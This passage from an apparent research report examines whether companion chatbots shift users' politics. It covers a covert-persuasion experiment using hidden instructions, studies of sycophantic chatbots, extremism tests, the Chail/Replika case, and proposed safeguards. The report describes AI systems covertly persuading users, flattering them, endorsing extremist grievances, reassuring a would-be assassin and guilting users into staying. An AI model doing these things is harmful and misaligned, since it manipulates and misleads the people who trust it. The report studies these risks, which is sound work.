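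The covert campaign had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on the basic income, the covert campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from no effect in a sample of this size. Weekly surveys showed no sign that covert influence built up over the two months.

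Timing explains part of the tenfold gap. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, but some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long the larger effect lasted. In the British experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same happened here, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

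The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant to argue its case. Those in the top third went on to have an average of 1.9 conversations in which it did so, compared with 0.8 for those in the bottom third, but the two groups' opinions shifted by about the same amount. Both averages are small, so the comparison can't show what effect 50 such conversations would have.

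These results suggest that the first chapter's formula for a companion's yearly influence, which multiplies exposure by susceptibility, may overstate that influence. If a tenth mention of basic income has less effect than the first, multiplying the first mention's effect by ten gives too high a total.

Some participants noticed. Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or continue using it. But their trust in the platform did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as before, perhaps because all participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

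An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle, and that covert persuasion can work if the conversation is about the relevant subject. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health, and to persuade "the way a thoughtful, well-read friend would". For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

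### Reach multiplied by effect

The result of the main experiment can be broken into two parts:

*effect in the whole group* = *share reached* × *effect on those reached*

Among people who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who encountered the topic, mainly because some mentions of basic income did not argue for either side. The effect on the people reached was 0.068 standard deviations, which gives an average effect of about 0.034 when those not reached are included (0.51 × 0.068).

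The multiplication is not independent evidence, because Velez and colleagues obtained the 0.068 by dividing the overall effect by the share reached. This calculation is valid only if the instruction had no influence on anyone who never saw such an argument. The 0.068 is also imprecise, since its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.136.

Still, the two parts help explain why the covert campaign achieved so little. Reaching everyone would only have doubled its effect, to 0.068. That is still about five times smaller than 0.36, because each argument had so little effect. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Recency also mattered. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, though these people were not a random group.

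The next table changes the two numbers to see what a companion might do. Only the first row describes something that happened.

| Case | Share reached | Effect on those reached (SD) | Effect in the whole group (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The covert campaign, as measured | 0.51 | 0.068 | 0.03 |
| Hypothetical: passing remarks that reach nearly everyone | 0.9 | 0.068 | 0.06 |
| Hypothetical: covert argument in conversations about the subject | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
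| Hypothetical: conversations as persuasive as the open one | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Hypothetical: equally persuasive conversations that few users have | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

If views follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.32 would move a person with average views to about the 63rd percentile, and an effect of 0.06 would move them to about the 52nd. A companion that inserted political remarks into nearly everyone's conversations would therefore still have little influence, unless the remarks became real discussions. In the opposite case, shown in the last row, a companion as persuasive as the open chatbot would have no more overall effect than the covert campaign if only a tenth of its users ever talked politics with it.

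Velez and colleagues point out that even an average effect as small as theirs could decide a close election, and a company with a hundred million users would need to change very few minds in each thousand to do so. This danger comes from the number of users, whether or not they are isolated.

### From an assistant to a companion

Whether these results apply to companion chatbots depends first on how often users talk to them about politics, which nobody seems to have measured. Zhang and colleagues came closest by analyzing 4,664 chat sessions that Character.AI users donated. Emotional support appeared in 80% of the sessions, romantic role-play in 68% and dark or taboo role-play in 31%. Politics was not a category, but one theme, which covered debates and strategic analysis, included a user who argued with a chatbot about whether trans girls should play in girls' sports. The other examples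 of that theme were about the meaning of life and heavy metal.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion chatbots, found similar results. The most common topics were casual conversation and entertainment, followed by mental health, future plans and problems with other people.

Politics could still come up more often than these lists suggest. The donated sessions averaged about 100 messages, half of them presumably from the user. If one user message in a thousand were political, about 5% of sessions would contain politics, roughly the rate for Claude. Users could also remove sensitive passages before donating their chats, and some may have removed political ones. Researchers who study assistants also miss politics that comes up in fiction. Zu excluded fictional politics from his count, but a user who spends a month role-playing the aide of a nationalist president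 has heard many nationalist arguments.

A companion can also bring up politics more freely. An assistant seems odd if it mentions basic income while fixing a spreadsheet, so the researchers had to restrain theirs. A companion can say that something in the news upset it, and the user may take this for ordinary conversation and reply. That reply could start the kind of discussion that shifted opinions in the experiments.

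A companion chatbot might also be more persuasive than the assistant in the study because some people keep a companion for years, while participants had known the assistant for only four weeks when the campaign began. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. Someone who suspects an assistant of bias can switch to another in a minute, whereas a user who is attached to a companion would have to give up a relationship.

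Several of the findings also suggest limits on how much companion chatbots can persuade. The most persuasive chatbots recited facts, and a boyfriend character would soon seem out of character if it made 22 checkable claims about pension reform. Basic income was an easy subject for persuasion, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarized issues, where most people have already taken a side. An attached user who discovers a hidden agenda might also feel betrayed, and could react more strongly than someone who finds an assistant slightly biased.

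In the experiment, views moved by 0.060 standard deviations among participants who trusted the platform before the covert campaign, compared with 0.021 among those who did not. The difference is in the direction expected from premise 3, but it was not statistically significant. If trust made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance 38% of the time. Even the larger shift was small, and trusting an assistant to plan a holiday is very different from loving a companion.

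The experiment provides no direct evidence about isolated people. Velez and colleagues compared their groups on 20 characteristics, including age, income, ideology and frequency of AI use, but none concerned loneliness or social contact. Lonely participants might have encountered the topic more often, or changed their views more when they did, but this can't be determined from the published results. The covert campaign had a larger effect on the platform's heaviest users, although most differences between subgroups could have been due to chance. Heavy use is also a poor measure of isolation, as the Character.AI survey showed.

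## When a companion confirms or corrects what its user believes

The covert campaign in the previous chapter had an agenda but influenced almost no one. The other worry from the first chapter is that a companion with no agenda will agree with a user who has nobody else to object. But a chatbot could also be useful to isolated users by correcting them when nothing else in their lives does.

### How agreement could harden a view

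Suppose a man who lives alone loses his job at a warehouse. He tells his companion that the company pushed him out to make room for migrants, and it replies that he has every right to be angry. The reply is kind, but the companion has accepted his explanation without checking it. A former colleague could have told him that the whole night shift lost their jobs, but he speaks to nobody that week. The next evening he says that companies all over the country are doing this on purpose, and the companion agrees. Within a month he is talking about a plot, although the companion never suggested one.

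In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in emotional attachment. The user takes a small step, the chatbot accepts it, and the next step starts from there, until the chatbot accepts things it would have rejected at the beginning. They tested eight models with simulated users who grew steadily more attached, and six reinforced the attachment significantly more than in ordinary conversations. That count is based on scores from one of the two AI models that rated the replies, and the two raters reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 comparisons.

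The same may happen with political beliefs. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (Agência FAPESP, 2026) describes a study in which all 21 language models tested shifted what they wrote towards the user's political leaning. Researchers at Penn State and MIT found that chatbots become more likely to agree with users or mirror their views during long conversations in which the chatbots store details about the users. Companion chatbots are designed to hold long conversations and remember what users tell them.

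A little arithmetic shows how much repeated agreement can do. Someone who treats each agreement as separate evidence should update like this:

*odds after n agreements* = *odds before* × *r*ⁿ

Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance of a plot, which is odds of 1 to 4, and assumes his companion is 1.5 times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. Each time it agrees that there is a plot, he multiplies his odds by 1.5, so after ten agreements they are about 14 to 1, or a 94% chance. But if the companion agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be at 20%.

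A user who realises this can ignore bare agreement, but one-sided facts are harder to discount because each may be true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, distinguish sycophancy, in which a chatbot gives a biased selection of replies, from hallucination, in which it introduces falsehoods. If the man's companion mentions only firms that replaced local staff with migrants, he will overestimate how common this is, even if every example is true.

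Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle about finding a hidden rule. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and a player guesses "rising even numbers". Examples such as 8, 10, 12 fit both, so a chatbot that offers only such examples will make the player surer of the wrong answer. An example such as 3, 5, 9 would reveal the mistake.

Careful reasoning may not be enough to protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into delusion while talking to one. According to Singh and colleagues, neither preventing hallucinations nor warning the user about sycophancy was a sufficient safeguard in the model. This shows that such a spiral is possible, but not how often it happens to real people, who may get bored, change the subject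 or notice that the chatbot agrees with everything.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

The most direct evidence on political opinions comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues. Hedrih (2026) describes the paper's three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, all participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were.

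The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Agreeable chatbots both validate their users and give them one-sided facts. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, separated the two by having some chatbots give facts on one side of the issue while others only validated or disagreed with the user.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a chatbot that agreed with people made them more extreme, by 2.7 percentage points, and more certain, by 4.0. A chatbot that challenged them made them less extreme, by 2.3 points. These changes are small compared with the 9.4 points that openly persuasive chatbots achieved in the British experiments, although the measures differ. Someone who already holds a strong view also has little room to become more extreme.

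The chatbot with no special instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme. A model may therefore favour its user's views, as all 21 models did in the study that Agência FAPESP describes, but not enough to make those views more extreme in one conversation. Companions could behave differently, since their makers often instruct them to be supportive.

In the third experiment, one-sided facts made participants' views more extreme, while validation increased their enjoyment. Iyer reports that when the chatbots gave no facts, whether they agreed or disagreed made no difference to extremity. A companion that only tells its user he is right may therefore please him without changing his politics much, but one that also finds him supporting evidence would be a greater danger.

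Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that validation hardens views. In Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a control group spent six minutes discussing American support for Ukraine with a chatbot instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinion. The gap between liberals and conservatives in this group did not change. However, the chatbot also had instructions to keep people from changing their opinions, which may explain the result.

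Agreement can also affect whom people turn to next. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict left participants more convinced they were in the right. According to Iyer's account of an earlier version of the paper, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

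In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, participants felt less need to discuss their problem further and expected it to take more effort to feel understood by the people closest to them. In the three-week study, they also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. If the same happens with politics, the man from the warehouse might stop ringing his brother, who always argues with him.

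None of these experiments shows that isolated people become more fixed in their beliefs than others do. A single online session doesn't measure what happens afterwards, when a sociable person's friends have a chance to disagree.

### How chatbots respond to extremist grievances

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested how chatbots respond to users with hateful views. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes 180 conversations with ten chatbots, some since superseded. Analysts posed as people who were curious about antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. They coded 1,800 replies by type and scored each from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

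| Chatbot | Replies that mainly endorsed the user's framing without challenge | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Nomi (companion) | 48.9% | 2.2 |
| Replika (companion) | 42.5% | 2.2 |
| Gemini | 23.9% | 1.9 |
| Character.AI (companion) | 20.6% | 1.6 |
| Meta AI | 19.4% | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok | 3.3% to 7.2% | 1.1 to 1.4 |

Two of the three companions were clearly worse than the assistants, but Character.AI scored better than Gemini. Conversations also got riskier as they went on. Between the first reply and the tenth, the average risk score rose by 1.5 points for Nomi and 0.8 for Replika, while Claude's did not change. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a conversation in which Nomi gradually yielded to a user who blamed feminism for harming men. After ten exchanges, it said it would no longer defend feminism. The harm to a real user would come from winning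 the argument so easily.

The comparison with assistants is not entirely fair. The analysts set up the companions as loyal, edgy, judgement-free friends, which invites agreement, and they pressed harder whenever a chatbot gave way. Some real users choose such personalities, but nobody knows how many. Companions also wrote much shorter replies, averaging 61 words against 393 for the general-purpose chatbots. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, it was one-sided facts that hardened opinions, so a short endorsement from Nomi may affect a user's opinions less than one would expect from its score.

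Arya, a chatbot run by the far-right-friendly platform Gab, had by far the worst results. It actively encouraged or escalated extremist views in about three quarters of its replies. Arya is not a companion, and its slant comes from its operator, so its results fall under the concern about deliberate influence.

People could also create characters that imitate extremist leaders on platforms where users can publish their own characters. There is little good evidence on how many such characters exist or how they affect the people who talk to them. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, made AI the theme of his 2025 annual report (Allen, 2025, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*). According to Dukić and colleagues, Hall considers mainstream chatbots a potentially greater risk than purpose-built "terrorist chatbots".

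The Christchurch Call Foundation has built a more formal test, called Elevate. The foundation supports an agreement that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, who works on the test, in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* Rice's team noticed that most safety work on terrorism dealt with whether chatbots give attackers practical help, and wanted to study how chatbots affect someone whose motivation is still developing.

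Elevate tested 11 chatbots in conversations with simulated users. Some users ask for information about extremist ideas, and the chatbot has to recognise when it should decline to answer fully. Others bring a grievance, and the chatbot has to respond without making it more ideological. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the panel reviewing the scenarios includes people who work directly with those leaving violent extremism. The project uses both AI and human judges, but treats the experts' scores as the standard.

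A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges fail it. The foundation chose a majority rule over unanimity because even experts disagree about when a complaint becomes dangerous. This uncertainty is a serious problem for companions in particular. Most lonely people who complain about immigration are only complaining, and a companion that treated every complaint as a warning sign would be unbearable and would drive some of them to less careful products.

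Both tests measure what chatbots write, so they cannot show how the replies affect a person. People often turn to criminal cases for evidence of those effects.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives the fullest public account of his relationship with a Replika companion.

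Chail had struggled to find settled work since leaving college. His twin sister had gone to university in the autumn of 2020, and his grandmother had died. A psychiatrist described him as socially isolated, lonely, angry and frustrated. Yet he lived at home, and on the morning of his arrest he sent a video to his sister and about thirty other people. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except his companion, Sarai. His family and friends could not object to a plan they knew nothing about, so his isolation on this subject came more from secrecy than from a lack of contacts.

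He joined Replika on 2 December and told Sarai three days later that he was an assassin, asking whether it still loved him. When he asked if it thought he was mad or delusional, it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. But when he said on 11 December that he would probably die, Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, then agreed that they would be united in death.

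Chail thought of killing the Queen long before he started using the app. The judge found that he had the idea earlier in 2021 and had applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow in November. He said he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops killed Indian civilians.

The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about Chail's state of mind. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had each been in charge of his care at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, concluded that he was autistic and had become psychotic, meaning he had lost touch with reality. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, rejected both diagnoses and thought Chail had always been able to recognise that he was talking to an AI.

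Brown and Blackwood agreed more closely about the chatbot's influence. Brown thought that Chail's lonely, depressed and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to have given him. Blackwood thought the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

The judge largely preferred the evidence of Brown and Hafferty. He accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and was deluded in believing that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But he found that the idea of killing the Queen had come before the psychosis and was not a product of it. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in Broadmoor, with a further five years on licence.

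The judge did not find that the chatbot, Sarai, had caused or encouraged the crime, and he didn't need to, because his task was to decide how responsible Chail was. He did accept that Chail gave up his plan after remembering that Sarai had said his purpose was to live, so on the judge's account the companion's clearest effect was to help stop the attack.

Dukić and colleagues go further than the court, writing that Chail's fantasy grew through sustained interaction with the chatbot into a belief system that made the planned killing seem moral. The dates count against this, since he had been planning for months and used the app for only 23 days. The chatbot's agreement could still have helped keep an existing plan going. If Chail had told a friend in early December what he told Sarai, the friend might have called the police.

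### Why cases cannot show how common the harm is

ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its own analysis covers twelve plots and concentrates on practical assistance, not on how the plotters came to their beliefs. It cites other research arguing that chatbots' features reinforce radicalization instead of reducing it. That is a judgement about design, and plotters may have been fully committed before they asked a chatbot for help.

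Counting such cases cannot show how much chatbots contribute to violence. If 60% of young men use chatbots, about seven of every twelve young male attackers will have used one even if chatbots have no effect. As more people use them, more attackers will too. Measuring an effect would require comparing how common attacks are among users and among similar people who don't use chatbots, and attacks are so rare that a reliable comparison would need an enormous sample.

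Known cases are also a biased sample, because they come to light when police search an attacker's phone and find the conversations. If a companion talks a user out of a violent fantasy, nobody has a reason to search that user's phone. Even if chatbots calmed a hundred such people for every one they encouraged, the public record would consist almost entirely of those they encouraged. The record could also understate the harm, because a chatbot could harden the views of thousands of users who never break a law.

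The cases show that a companion can respond to a dangerous statement with reassurance, which is reason enough to test for it. But they are poor evidence about ordinary lonely users, who are far more likely to become unpleasant about politics than to become violent.

### Chatbots that correct people

Someone with few ties may go years without hearing a good argument against a false belief. Friends and relatives may have stopped arguing, or may never have known enough to argue well. A chatbot can keep responding for longer than they would and can look up the details. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) considers AI dialogue as a way to prevent violent extremism, a field that struggles to reach people who rarely attend offline programmes.

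The best-known evidence is a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, which Walter cites. About 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to those reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. This is the reverse of the spiral described above, because the chatbot answers the user's stated belief with facts that count against it.

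Walter tested a similar approach on political polarization. In his first experiment, 811 Americans with a view for or against supporting Ukraine talked to GPT-4o for six minutes. Half were assigned a depolarizing chatbot, which had fact-checked arguments and instructions to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and the rest talked to the validating chatbot described earlier. The depolarizing chatbot reduced people's distance from the middle by 0.39 points more than the validating one, and it shrank the gap between liberals and conservatives by 15%. The effect was still significant a month later in a survey disguised as an unrelated study. But most people gave the same answer after the conversation as before.

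His second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for success, and with a plain list of the same arguments. People's views moved towards the middle in all three groups, though the change was not significant among those who talked to a human. No method was significantly better than another. The arguments apparently mattered more than the conversation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct people at little expense, but there is no sign that a companion's warmth would add anything.

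Moving someone's opinion to the middle does not necessarily correct it. The midpoint of Walter's scale was keeping support for Ukraine at its current level, a policy that might be wrong. Conspiracy theories, by contrast, usually involve factual questions with right answers. A companion that pushed every opinion towards the centre would be promoting a political position, even if many people found that position agreeable.

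### Whether a companion would do the same

The chatbots in these trials had instructions to change people's minds, an aim that conflicts with a companion's usual instructions to be good company. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the depolarizing chatbot less than the validating one. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A company that adjusts its companion to users' ratings will therefore tend to remove the disagreement that made the trials work, unless it deliberately keeps it. The next chapter covers possible rules for this.

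People respond when a chatbot disagrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that opposed their opinion, reinforced it or stayed balanced. Of those who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their opinions, compared with 33% and 31% in the other two groups. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to reliably distinguish the opposing chatbot from the reinforcing one.

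A companion might also disagree so gently that its user doesn't notice. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that posed as members of the participant's own political group or the opposing one. When the chatbot disagreed, participants were less likely to perceive its position correctly, particularly if it posed as a member of their own group. A respectful tone may have hidden the disagreement. That may not matter if users absorb the arguments anyway, but a companion that hedges every objection to protect the relationship could fail to correct its users' beliefs.

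Still, some chatbots are both friendly and firm. In tests by Dukić and colleagues, Claude consistently de-escalated conversations, and in one it encouraged the user to talk to people he trusted. ChatGPT offered emotional validation in 43% of its replies, nearly as often as Character.AI, but it seldom endorsed a hateful claim. A chatbot can sympathize with a man who lost his job and still point out that everyone else on the night shift lost theirs too.

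A companion may even have an advantage over the chatbots in the trials. In Walter's data, people who trusted the source and felt they had learned something changed their opinions more, while enjoyment made no difference once he accounted for trust and perceived learning. If attachment makes a companion more persuasive, it should make its corrections more persuasive as well as its propaganda. Isolated users would have the most to gain from the corrections because they hear so few.

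## Safeguards and what justifies them

Users who trust a companion enough to accept its corrections may also accept whatever its operator or a sponsor wants them to believe. A good safeguard would keep operators and sponsors from using that trust to promote their own views, while still letting the companion correct users' mistakes. Its justification shouldn't depend on lonely people being unusually easy to persuade, because no experiment has yet shown that they are.

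### Why exploiting loneliness is wrong

Suppose a campaign group secretly pays the maker of Ruth's companion to have the chatbot support the driving charge. The companion tells her, correctly, that the charge would make the buses faster, and adds that her yes vote would mean a lot to it. Ruth might have voted yes anyway, and she may get a better bus service, so it is fair to ask how she has been wronged.

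Her complaint is that the operator used her need for companionship to get something unrelated to it. The same complaint could be made about a carer who is a housebound man's only visitor and brings him a petition to sign every week. Even if the petitions are all for good causes, the man can't refuse as freely as someone with other visitors, and the carer knows it. The pressure would be the same whether or not the petitions were accurate.

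The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that exploitation can leave both sides better off and still be wrong, because one side takes unfair advantage of the other's position. Robert Goodin, another philosopher, argued that people have a duty to protect those who are especially vulnerable to them, and that exploitation violates this duty. On either view, a sponsored appeal to Ruth's affection is wrong even if it is true and fails to change her vote. She is vulnerable because she has few alternatives, so she would lose more than Sam would by leaving the companion.

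Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe how a companion chatbot that imitates the signals of friendship can make its user feel obligations towards it, such as loyalty, which a company can then exploit. They also suggest that lonely people are more susceptible to such manipulation, but they present no new data on this.

It is not inherently wrong for a companion chatbot to discuss politics with a lonely person. If Ruth asks about the charge and the chatbot answers honestly, nobody has exploited her.

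### The paternalism objection

A companion chatbot that changed the subject whenever an isolated user mentioned the election would be paternalistic, because it would interfere with her choices for her own good. It would treat her as less competent than a neighbour with a busier social life. She would also lose more than the neighbour, who can talk about the election with friends. Lonely adults in a democracy have the same vote as everyone else, and they are entitled to hear arguments about how to use it, including bad ones.

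The evidence strengthens the objection to a special rule for lonely users. Studies link loneliness to some political views, but not to being worse at judging arguments. Such a rule would also require someone to identify these users, and a list of them would be useful to a manipulative campaign.

The objection works against rules that limit what users may hear or discuss, but it is much weaker against rules that limit what operators may do to them. A law against hidden fees doesn't insult customers, even though it protects careless ones most. A safeguard can therefore meet both concerns if it stops operators from exploiting users' relationships with chatbots, applies to users regardless of their social lives, and leaves them free to discuss anything they bring up. A ban on secretly sponsored advocacy meets this standard, but a ban on all political talk doesn't, because it restricts what users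 can discuss.

### Limiting warmth

The most direct way to weaken a companion chatbot's influence is to make it act less like a companion, for example by training it not to claim feelings, plead for attention or describe a life it doesn't have. Warmer chatbots cause more attachment, but in the British trial attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking behaviour, so a rule that removed only the most effusive behaviour could leave users more attached than before. It is also unclear whether colder companions would be less persuasive, since warmth used on its own made the assistant in the flood-barrier experiment less persuasive.

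Such limits can also hurt users, as happened in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services* (2026) took effect on 15 July. They forbid providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes how the country's two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, responded by giving users ten days' notice and then closing the custom characters they had built. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, and one group was angry at losing companions they had come to see as lovers. Smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to products with weaker protections.

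A narrower rule in the same measures requires providers to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids them from obstructing the exit by prolonging the conversation. This would prohibit the guilt and teasing that five of the six companion apps in the American audit used when people said goodbye. The rule is easier to defend because it takes away nothing that users are likely to want and doesn't require anyone to decide which users are lonely.

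### Keeping politics and affection apart

Operators could bar a companion chatbot from raising politics unless the user does so first, which would limit exposure to unsolicited political content. They could also bar it from making affection depend on the user's opinions, which would remove one form of pressure to agree. Users could still discuss any subject they choose. No published experiment seems to have tested either rule in a companion chatbot, so the case for them rests mainly on principle.

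The first rule needs a definition of politics. If a user complains about her rent, a companion that brings up rent control may be helping her, even though she hasn't mentioned it. Role-play is harder, because a character who advises a fictional president can't avoid politics. Some adults may want a companion with strong political opinions. A reasonable rule would let them choose one openly and prevent the operator from changing those opinions without telling them.

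A companion can break the second rule without stating any condition. For example, it might reply to one opinion with three affectionate sentences and to the opposite opinion by curtly changing the subject. Testers could detect this by sending the same messages from two simulated users who differ only in their politics, then comparing how warm the replies are. Neither rule covers a companion that agrees with everything, because the user raises the politics and the affection is unconditional.

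### Balance and disagreement

When a user asks about a contested issue, a companion can give the best arguments on each side. In experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, which indirectly supports this approach. Developers can check for balance by sending matching requests from opposing political sides to a model and comparing the depth and tone of its answers. Anthropic published a test of this kind in 2025.

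Presenting both sides of a question can mislead when the evidence strongly favours one. A user who asks whether 5G transmitters caused COVID-19 needs to hear that they did not. Someone also has to decide which positions count as the sides of a debate, and that decision can favour the status quo. Companions' short replies often make balance harder. Two fair arguments about pension reform will not fit comfortably into 60 words, so a companion may need to give the second in its next message or ask whether the user wants to hear it.

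Training against sycophancy addresses cases where the user already has a view. Developers can show a model the same factual question from users with opposite opinions and reward it for giving both the same answer. The model may still express the answer differently, for example by acknowledging that one user has just lost his job.

This training works against other pressures on the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, saying it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found that year that models trained to be warmer made more factual errors and endorsed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the users expressed sadness. A lonely person confiding in a companion may therefore get less accurate answers than someone asking the same question in a good mood.

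Developers can also overcorrect by building a model that disagrees by reflex. Such a model is no more accurate than a sycophantic one, and users are likely to see it as biased and leave. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, validation without facts did little to make views more extreme. Developers who want to reduce political harm should therefore focus on how a companion selects facts, and can leave most of its sympathy unchanged.

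### Warnings

Warnings have the best direct evidence of all these safeguards. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice with 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The notice said that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. Participants then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to change their minds.

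In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some read the general warning, and others also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, but the two effects did not differ significantly. Tested alone, the general warning's effect fell just short of statistical significance.

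Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. They did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48%. Most participants talked to a chatbot that argued against their starting opinion, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. This drift would add equally to the measured change in the warned and unwarned groups, so the warning would have removed a larger share of the change that came from persuasion. On the other hand, the true reduction could be smaller if some people who had just read about manipulation were reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds.

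The experiments don't show how well warnings would work in companion chatbots. Participants read the notice just before a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and Orchinik and Rand did not report results for lonely people. Someone who sees the same notice every evening for two years will probably stop reading it. Even those who read it may think it applies to other chatbots and not to a companion they know well. A bill in the New York State Senate would require companion websites to display a warning that the chatbot can foster dependency and carries a psychological risk. That wording might help people decide whether to use a companion, but unlike the tested notice, it doesn't mention persuasion.

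A warning could also make users discount everything a chatbot tells them about politics, which would weaken good arguments and corrections of false beliefs along with propaganda. Orchinik and Rand tested contested issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. This gap is important for isolated users, who hear few corrections. Still, warnings are easy to defend against the charge of paternalism, since they give people information and leave the decision to them.

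### Reminders that the companion is a machine

The safeguard that legislators like most is a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. Such reminders correct only the mistaken belief that the companion is human, which few people who download Replika hold. Freire and colleagues discuss the "ELIZA effect", named after an early, very simple chatbot whose users saw understanding and empathy that it did not have. They suggest that today's fluent models strengthen the effect, so users may still have the impression that the companion has a mind after seeing a reminder.

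A reminder that the chatbot is a machine also does not warn users about persuasion or suggest that someone might be using the chatbot for political purposes. It could even make the chatbot seem more neutral to any users who think a machine has no reason to take sides.

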